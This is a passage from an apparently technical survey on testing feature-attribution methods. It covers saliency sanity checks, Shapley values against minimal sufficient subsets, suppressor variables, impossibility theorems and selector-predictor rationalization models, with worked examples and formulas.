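Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random network does. In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.

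In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

Each image in the third task consisted of two small ImageNet photographs side by side. One photograph came from a group of five classes such as "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a group such as "baboon" and "payphone". The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld adapted the network ResNet-18 to this task until it reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps then had positive scores only on the relevant photograph, for example the espresso. The maps of a random network and of ResNet-18 before the adaptation had positive scores on both photographs.

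These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They are a weaker defence of the method, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and didn't report similarity scores. Training on a new task may also change a network's early layers, so the maps could depend on those layers but not on the later ones. The corrected test is also lenient, since a method normally passes if its maps differ on just one task. Yona and Greenfeld concede this, and conclude that a carefully performed test may be too weak to separate the existing methods and gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

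Other researchers have extended the tests from classifiers to object detectors, which both locate and name objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that explanations for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

### How noise earns a good score

In a randomization test, less similarity counts as better. That creates a loophole, because random noise is not similar to anything. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that SSIM rewards it. For matching patches of two maps A and B, SSIM is

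[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average score in a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. The theorem covers maps with fixed averages and a covariance that isn't negative. Among these, the expected absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

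C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

This bound holds because the second factor equals it when σ_AB is zero, and the first factor has an absolute value of at most 1, since 2|μ_A μ_B| is never more than μ_A² + μ_B². For example, with variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.0009, the bound is about 0.01, on a scale where identical maps score 1.

An attribution method that outputs a fresh random number for every pixel has zero covariance and so scores almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove similar theorems for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so replacing SSIM with either measure doesn't fix this problem.

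The problem also affects real methods. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so erratically that they statistically resemble noise. A gradient map may change completely after randomization because it depends on the weights, because it is noisy, or both. The similarity score can't separate these causes, so we can't safely infer that the gradient is a better explainer than guided backpropagation just because its maps change more.

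### Parts of the network that randomization leaves alone

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay similar after randomization. Cascading randomization starts at the top layer, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure. The network can then be written as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the trained lower layers and g for the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful explainer must give that pixel a score of zero before and after g is randomized.

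They showed this with VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest five times. In the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the surface of a lake, skin and grass remained irrelevant each time, while the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick still stood out.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs, equal in number, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's contribution is positive, the chance that the second group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3%, according to a second theorem in the paper. The parts of an image that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, even though the layers above it have random weights.

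Skip connections are another reason an explanation can stay similar after a layer is randomized. In networks such as ResNet, they carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, so randomizing the layer affects only part of the signal. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. The explanation also hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output had hardly changed.

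This argument is strongest for the early steps of the cascade and for tests that scramble a single layer. It is weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer is left, and Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation maps almost unchanged even there. To explain that result, one has to rely on the objection about the task or accept that the method mostly copies the image.

### The disagreement with occlusion tests

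Binder and colleagues began their investigation because randomization and occlusion tests ranked the same methods in nearly opposite order. They used three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images. In the occlusion test, which is a deletion test for images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with blurred copies.

Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse than all three on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues put the discrepancy down to noise and to the parts of the network that randomization leaves unchanged. They recommend using randomization only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They add that a half-random network is unlike anything people deploy, whereas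 an occlusion test is run on the trained network itself.

The occlusion result doesn't fully resolve the doubts about guided backpropagation. Blurring removes edges and texture but preserves the average colour, so it changes patches with many edges the most. A map that only traced edges would rank those patches highest, and blurring them could lower the model's confidence quickly even though the map contained no information about the model. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have shown how much of the advantage comes from this effect, but Binder and colleagues didn't include one.

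### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first changed the order, randomizing from the bottom layer up so that no trained features survived beneath the randomized layers. In either order, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first step, but the maps changed faster when randomization started at the bottom. The maps from guided backpropagation and the z⁺ version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed noticeably. The ranking of the methods shifted only slightly.

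**Smooth version.** This deals with noise by averaging it away before the comparison. It adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each noisy copy with both the original and the randomized network, and compares the two averages:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

Here eᵢ is the original network's map for the i-th copy, êᵢ is the randomized network's map for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A low q is still good. Hedström and colleagues found that results settled at about N = 50.

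As expected from the noise argument, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of the difference between the best and worst methods. On this evidence, the bias that Binder and colleagues proved isn't the main reason the methods score differently.

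**Efficient version.** This does without a similarity measure. It computes one map before randomization, e, and one after the whole network has become random, ê, and calculates how much more complex the second is:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

The complexity ξ of a map is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ of its scores after they are sorted into 100 bins, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. It is 0 if all scores fall into one bin and log 100 if they are spread evenly. A random network has nothing informative to explain, so randomization should make the map more disordered and q should be positive. An explainer that outputs noise no longer benefits, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomization, so its q is about zero.

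However, the entropy does not depend on where the scores are in the image. If randomization moved all the relevance from a dog to the sofa behind it, the same scores would fall into the same bins and q would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely. The Efficient version can therefore miss the kind of change that the original test was designed to detect.

Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods and a baseline of random scores, using two ImageNet networks and two smaller ones. No method was best in every setting. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original test's result. The random baseline ranked lower than it had on the original test, but not always last. In some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly below it.

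They also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives nearly the same scores after a tiny disturbance to the image or the weights, and clearly different ones after a large disturbance. Across 16 combinations of network and explainers, the average was 0.65 for the Efficient version, 0.62 for the Smooth version and 0.61 for the original. The original was never the best of the three, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The improvements are small, and all three tests are still far from 1.

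The attributions from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the network was randomized. All of the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass if one follows Binder and colleagues and checks only whether the attributions changed.

### A wrong map can pass

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Researchers still use it this way, as in the 2026 paper on SVD-Fusion CAM.

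An explainer can pass both the weight test and the label test and still always be wrong, because the tests check only whether its map depends on the model. One example is an explainer that outputs the gradient map turned upside down. Whenever the gradient map changes, the upside-down map changes by the same amount, so it gets the same rank correlation and SSIM as the gradient map and also passes both tests. Yet if the network recognises a bird at the top of a photograph, the upside-down map highlights the grass at the bottom.

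## More than one right answer to which features mattered

To count an explainer's errors, researchers need to know the correct attributions. One might expect these to be obvious for a model simple enough to read. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, describe a model with four rules for which they are not. The model scores the sentiment of a film review by applying the first rule that fits:

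1. If the review contains "very good", the score is 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", the score is 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", the score is 0.6.
4. Otherwise, the score is 0.

The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." gets 0.9 under the first rule, and there are two accurate views of which words mattered. On one view, only "very" and "good" mattered, because the model never checked for "nice". On the other, "nice" mattered more than "very", because if "good" were removed, "nice" would still give a score of 0.7, while "very" would have no effect.

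### Average effect and sufficiency

The other words never affect the score, so the eight subsets of "very", "good" and "nice" cover everything the model can do with this review.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| very, nice | 0.7 |
| good, nice | 0.7 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 |

Averaging what each word adds over the six possible orders of arrival gives the Shapley values:

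| Order of arrival | "good" adds | "nice" adds | "very" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.417** | **0.367** | **0.117** |

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

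φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and m(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features S that meets two conditions:

- m(S) = m(x), so these features alone give the same prediction as the full input x.
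- m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every smaller set S′ contained in S, so no part of S would have been enough.

Only {very, good} qualifies here. The full set of three words also scores 0.9, but it isn't minimal, because "nice" can go.

Shapley values describe how much each word matters on average across different combinations of the input's words, while a minimal sufficient subset describes which words were enough for this prediction with this input. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a fair way to divide winnings among players, so a player who could have won a lot with other teammates gets a share. Camburu calls the first kind of attribution a "neighbourhood" explanation and the second a "pointwise" explanation. For "The movie was good.", both consist of "good" alone, and she suspects that such agreement has kept people from noticing the difference.

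Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the change in the output, absent features get zero, and if a feature adds at least as much to every subset in one model as in another, its score in the first model is at least as high. Anyone who accepts those properties has to divide the change in the output this way, but a user may want to know something other than average effects.

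Lundberg and Lee also told participants a story about three people whose pay depended on the highest of their scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. They reported that participants divided the pay 3, 2 and 0, which matches the Shapley values. The minimal sufficient subset would contain only the person who scored 5. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee did not report how many participants there were or what instructions they received.

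Sundararajan and colleagues had touched on the ambiguity earlier, with the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither can raise the minimum while the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the two methods subjective. The minimal sufficient subset is {x₁, x₂}, since setting either input to zero makes the output zero. Integrated gradients therefore measures something different in this example, roughly which input limited the output.

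### Redundant words, cancellation and deletion

A word is redundant if the model would make the same prediction without it because another word is enough to produce that prediction. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", the rule model gives 0.7 because of "nice", and "good" is redundant. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A second model that starts at 0 and adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" gives the same prediction and has the same Shapley values, but removing either word changes its prediction. Only the minimal sufficient subsets, {nice} for the first model and {nice, good} for the second, distinguish the two.

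Words can also cancel, which means that each affects the prediction but their effects offset each other, so removing them together doesn't change it. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste and caps the total at 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it computes 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.

The minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}, which doesn't show that the model weighed the smell against the taste. The Shapley values give credit to the words about smell and taste, but they don't show that these two aspects cancel exactly. They also give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the aspects alike. Redundancy and cancellation also complicate the selector-predictor test.

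Some apparent effects arise only because deleting a word changes how the model processes the rest. Another of the beer models scores only the smell, and assigns each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell.", it assigns "peculiar" to the smell and gives −0.3. Deleting "Tastes" makes the smell the nearest aspect to "horrible" as well, and the score drops to −1. The Shapley calculation includes such deletions, so "Tastes" gets 0.26, about twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". Replacing "horrible" with "amazing" changes the Shapley values of all four words, even though the model's score for the smell stays the same. The minimal sufficient subset, {peculiar, smell}, seems to be the better description here.

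A minimal sufficient subset can also include a word that described something else in the full text. For example, a model that scores only taste receives the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." If only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are kept, the model applies that "amazing" to the taste. These two words are therefore formally a minimal sufficient subset, although the second "amazing" described the smell in the full review. The Shapley values are less misleading, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

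A prediction can have more than one sufficient subset of features. In "Tastes good, refreshing.", either sentiment word, together with "Tastes", would give the taste score of 0.6, so {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} are both sufficient. L2X returns only one subset. Camburu and colleagues point out that SIS, an explainer that returns several, would also miss the second here, because it requires subsets that don't overlap and both contain "Tastes". The Shapley values for "good" and "refreshing" are 0.1 each, which doesn't show whether the model needed one of them or both.

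Camburu and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of attribution together. For the beer with the amazing appearance, the Shapley values would show that smell and taste had some influence, and the minimal sufficient subset would show that this influence wasn't needed for the result. A reader could infer the cancellation from these two results. Using both wouldn't fix the artefacts, which come from running the model on altered text.

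### A feature the model needs but that says nothing about the label

Both notions so far concern the model. A third concerns the data, and under it a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The difference matters for suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label on their own but improve predictions when combined with other features.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a small example. The label z is −1 or 1. The first feature measures it with a disturbance d, and the second measures only the disturbance:

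x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. It needs x₂ to do this, although x₂ alone can't predict z better than chance. Similarly, a blood marker for a disease might have a different normal level in men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model can then diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees an attribution to sex might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

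Suppose z = 1 and d = 3, so x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The attributions then depend heavily on the method:

| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, with a missing feature set to 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, with a missing feature estimated from the other | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Minimal sufficient subset, with a missing feature set to 0 | included | included |
| Associated with the label | yes | no |

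The third row assumes that z is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and that d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. It shows that even the Shapley value is ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey explain that computing it requires deciding what the model outputs when a feature is absent. They note that replacing absent features independently of the others gives different Shapley values from estimating them from the others, unless the features are independent.

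Wilming and colleagues derived the attributions for a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The weights of the best possible classifier are in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the weight on x₂, the feature that looks useless, is 2.4 times as large as the weight on the informative feature. So users can't exclude suppressors by looking only at the top-ranked features. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, both kinds of SHAP and deletion tests all assign importance to x₂ whenever c isn't zero.

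Pattern is one method that gives x₂ exactly zero. It uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the first example, the output is z, which doesn't vary with d, so the covariance with x₂ is zero. Pattern can exclude suppressors because it uses the distribution of the data as well as the model.

### Benchmarks built on suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues had earlier turned the idea into a benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). They generated images of 8 by 8 pixels in which the label affected one blob in the upper left and another in the lower left. A random disturbance unrelated to the label affected the upper left and the upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left, but the benchmark counted any importance attributed to the right half as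 an error.

They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers reached near-perfect accuracy. They scored explainers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one, where 0.5 is chance. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and Pattern and three related methods approached a perfect score. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the disturbance in the upper right than to the label's blob in the lower left.

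Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this to problems that linear models can't solve. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds in 64-by-64-pixel images, and smoothed some of the backgrounds so that nearby pixels became correlated. A network could then use background pixels to remove noise from a block. They tested sixteen explainers on three types of model, using only models that were at least 80% accurate. Popular explainers often did no significantly better than random scores or edge detectors, and explanations varied widely between models for the same task.

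*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the block images, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to evaluate a method for reducing the credit given to suppressors. Another approach is to remove correlations from the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that, of the techniques it examined, only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence from the best classifier in the two-feature example.

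These scores do not measure how often a method is unfaithful to the model. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in their linear setting, the covariance between each pixel and the label is enough for an optimal score. Like the word-list "explainer" for film reviews, this covariance doesn't require a model. They also noticed that two of the best methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced maps for single images that barely resembled the images and closely matched the average map, so these methods may have scored well because they described the dataset rather than the model.

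Defining relevant features as those associated with the label also fails when features matter only in combination. In one of Clark and colleagues' tasks, every image contains both blocks, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match. Each block is bright in half of the images in each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues avoid the problem by also counting the pixels that they linked to the label when they constructed the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a similar example with binary features, where a wide class of association measures would score every feature zero.

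### Is crediting a suppressor an error?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for most of the purposes people have in mind, it is an error to give a high score to a feature unrelated to what the model predicts. A scientist looking for causes of a disease, or a doctor checking whether a model uses medically sensible features, will take a high score as a sign that the feature is related to the disease. The paper also discusses a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting information about sex, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from other features so that its output doesn't depend on it. An attribution to sex looks the same in both cases.

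They even question whether the model x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂, since its output is statistically independent of x₂. Whether changing x₂ affects the output depends on how it is changed. If the disturbance changes, x₁ and x₂ move together and the output stays the same. If someone changes only the value entered for x₂, the output changes by the same amount.

The second kind of change also happens in practice. If the sensor that measures x₂ fails and reports zero, the model returns z + d and may be badly wrong. An engineer who wants to prevent this needs an explainer that assigns importance to x₂. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence the output can help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues accept that a correct explanation can be defined in several ways.

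On its own, x₂ contains no information about the label, but it becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ = 4, for example, learning that x₂ = 3 reveals that z = 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias. Both z and x₂ affect x₁, and holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes. The model uses this association.

If faithfulness means describing what the model did, then crediting x₂ is correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that x₂ is related to the label. That mistake is a serious risk, and Haufe and colleagues are right that developers of explainers rarely warn about it. But a benchmark that penalises every credit to a suppressor tests whether users can safely make that inference from an explainer's output, and a perfectly faithful explainer would fail it.

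### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses a fourth question, which is how the output would change if the feature changed a little. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval. The theorems show that SHAP and integrated gradients can't be used to answer such questions reliably without further assumptions about the model.

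They apply to every method that satisfies completeness (relative to the average output, if there are several baseline inputs) and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function. The theorems also need two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
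- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

A model with one input shows why the attribution is uninformative. Let x = 1 and the baseline be 0. By completeness, the attribution is then f(1) − f(0). Suppose three models all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1. The first rises steadily, the second rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, and the third reaches 1 early and stays flat. All three get an attribution of 1, although a small increase in x would raise the output of the first, lower that of the second and leave that of the third unchanged.

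Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any behaviour near x and any number, some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its attribution. It follows that for any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right among models with the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, so it already achieves the maximum.

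This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

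Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorems when they present them as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradient, for example, answers the question perfectly if the change is small enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the result as unsurprising because a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear model. But the problem arises even in the three models above, which have at most two straight pieces each.

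The theorems also don't show that SHAP or integrated gradients calculate anything incorrectly. In the earlier example of an output that had levelled off, the gradient correctly gave the effect of a small change, and integrated gradients correctly gave the total change since the baseline. To find the effect of a small change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten features with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the input.

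### Choosing a notion before counting errors

If an explainer ranks "nice" above "very" for the film review, a test based on minimal sufficient subsets would count this as an error, whereas a test based on Shapley values would count the opposite ranking as an error. These error counts mean little unless the test's designers state which notion they used and why it suits the explainers under test. Chen and colleagues used artificial datasets to compare L2X, which looks for a sufficient subset, with Shapley methods. According to Camburu and colleagues, the two notions happened to agree on those datasets, but Chen and colleagues didn't mention this.

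Designers can also test only features on which the notions agree. The word "movie" never changes the rule model's score, whichever other words are present. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, and it can't belong to a minimal sufficient subset, because the subset would still be sufficient without it. An explainer that ranks "movie" above "good" is wrong by both notions. A benchmark based on association with the label might miss the error if "movie" were more common in favourable reviews.

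## How a selector-predictor model yields words known not to matter

Anyone who reads the four rules of the film-review model can see that "movie" never affects its score. A trained neural network has no such rules to read. Camburu and colleagues therefore used a network with two modules, a selector that picks some of the words in a review and a predictor that computes a rating from those words alone. If the rating depends only on the selected words, an explainer that gives first place to an unselected word has made a mistake. Their 2019 test, which Camburu extended in 2020, has five steps:

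1. Train a selector-predictor model on a real task, then freeze it.
2. Run the model on each review, and again on the selected words alone. Discard the review if the second run selects different words.
3. Remove the selected words one at a time. Discard the review if no removal changes the prediction by at least a set threshold.
4. Have the explainer rank all the words in each remaining review.
5. Count how often it ranks an unselected word above a word whose removal changed the prediction.

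### The model and its training

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) designed the model to give a short justification with each prediction. It reads a beer review and predicts the reviewer's rating of one aspect of the beer, such as its look or smell, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the beer got five stars for its look, and the justification is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

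The selector is a recurrent network that reads the review both forwards and backwards, so it can use the context on both sides of a word. It gives each word t a probability pₜ of being selected. During training, the model randomly selects the word (zₜ = 1) with that probability or leaves it out (zₜ = 0). In the simpler of two versions, the draws are independent, so the probability of a whole selection z is the product of the probabilities of the individual draws. In the other version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones. The predictor receives the selected words and outputs a rating.

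After training, Camburu replaces the random draws with a cut-off, so that the model selects a word if pₜ is at least 0.5. The same review then always leads to the same selection, and the model is

m(x) = pred(sel(x)) = pred(S)

where x is the review and S is the set of selected words. N stands for the unselected words.

Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. The two modules train together, and the only feedback from the data is the reviewer's rating y. The cost of a selection is

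cost(z) = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalizes each selected word, and the third penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for the beer justifications and made λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty for picking three adjacent words in the middle of a review is 3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0021, while the penalty for three separate words is 3 × 0.0003 + 6 × 0.0006 = 0.0045. The penalties can also lead the selector to pick words that don't matter. If it has already picked "smooth" and "creamy" from "smooth and creamy", adding "and" raises the penalty by 0.0003 for the extra word but lowers it by 0.0012 because there are two fewer switches.

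The predictor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the selector can't. A word is either in or out, so there is no derivative to pass back through the selection. Lei and colleagues instead minimise the expected cost over all selections. A review of l words has 2ˡ of them, far too many to add up, but the gradient with respect to the selector's weights θ can be rewritten as an average:

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ = E[ cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ ]

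The second step holds because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p, divided by p. Lei and colleagues estimate the average from a few sampled selections, using a reinforcement learning technique called REINFORCE.

Suppose there is a single word, and the selector converts a number a into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is currently 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to a is then 0.5 if the model selects the word and −0.5 if it doesn't. If the cost is 0.05 with the word and 0.25 without it, the expected gradient is

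½ × 0.05 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.05

Gradient descent therefore increases a, which raises the chance of selecting the word. But a gradient estimate from a single sample is either 0.025 or −0.125, so it has the wrong sign half of the time. With many words, the estimates can vary widely, as *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out.

### How unselected words can still matter

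*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) credits this design with a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. It is true that the predictor never receives the unselected words. The selector reads the whole review, however, and its choice of words can carry information about the ones it leaves out. Camburu and colleagues call such a code between the two modules a handshake, and illustrate it with a rule model that uses the first row that applies:

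| Review contains | Selector picks | Predictor returns |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| None of these | Nothing | 0.5 |

For "The movie was very good.", the selector picks "very" and the predictor returns 1. The predictor doesn't receive "good", but the selector picks "very" only when "good" comes next, so "very" encodes "very good". Deleting "good" from the review makes the selector pick nothing, and the score falls to 0.5. An explainer's decision to rank "good" first would therefore be well justified, but a test that treated all unselected words as irrelevant would count it as an error.

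Trained networks also learn such codes. L2X trains a selector and a predictor together, much as Lei and colleagues do. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used L2X to classify MNIST digits from a single selected pixel, with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

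Jethani and colleagues also prove that the training rewards such codes. If the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and each extra feature adds to the penalty, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The penalty meant to keep explanations short therefore also encourages codes.

A handshake can also arise when the selector uses one feature to decide which others to pick. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test shows abnormal troponin, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan may be the most informative evidence. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can use the troponin value to pick the appropriate image and then leave out troponin, even though troponin affected the prediction.

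The selector may be less likely to use a code when the model predicts beer ratings. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) trained the model of Lei and colleagues to classify beers' looks as good or bad. In a review that called the look "pretty gross", the model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" instead. According to the paper, such failures should be less common when the model predicts a numerical rating, as it does in the test of Camburu and colleagues, because a rating gives the selector more feedback than a yes-or-no label.

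Comparing the selections with human annotations wouldn't settle the question. Lei and colleagues report that 96% of the words their best model selected for a beer's appearance came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. But selecting only "very" from "very good" in such a sentence would also count as a success.

One response, used in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, is to train a third network to predict the label from the unselected words, and to train the selector to make that network fail. Jethani and colleagues evaluate selections with a separate model that they train on random subsets of the features, so that model has no opportunity to learn a code. Camburu and colleagues leave the training unchanged and discard the reviews in which a handshake may have occurred.

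### First filter: running the model on its own selection

The first filter keeps a review only if the selector, given S alone, selects all of S again:

sel(S) = S

It follows that the model makes the same prediction from S as from the full review:

m(S) = pred(sel(S)) = pred(S) = pred(sel(x)) = m(x)

The outer equalities hold by the definition of m. In the middle, pred(sel(S)) equals pred(S) because the review passed the filter, and S is defined as sel(x). S is therefore sufficient for the prediction.

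The proof requires the predictor to receive exactly the same input in both runs, which affects how S should be presented alone. Camburu and colleagues mention deleting the other words or replacing them with a neutral placeholder. If the predictor normally receives placeholders where the unselected words were, the second run has to keep them in the same positions.

The filter gives the right results for the handshake model:

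| Review | S | sel(S) | m(x) | m(S) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was very good. | very | nothing | 1 | 0.5 | Discard |
| The movie was not good. | not | nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | Discard |
| The movie was good. | good | good | 0.8 | 0.8 | Keep |

The empty selections in the table are realistic. When Camburu and colleagues gave their trained networks sentences that had nothing to do with beer, the networks sometimes selected nothing and returned a default score.

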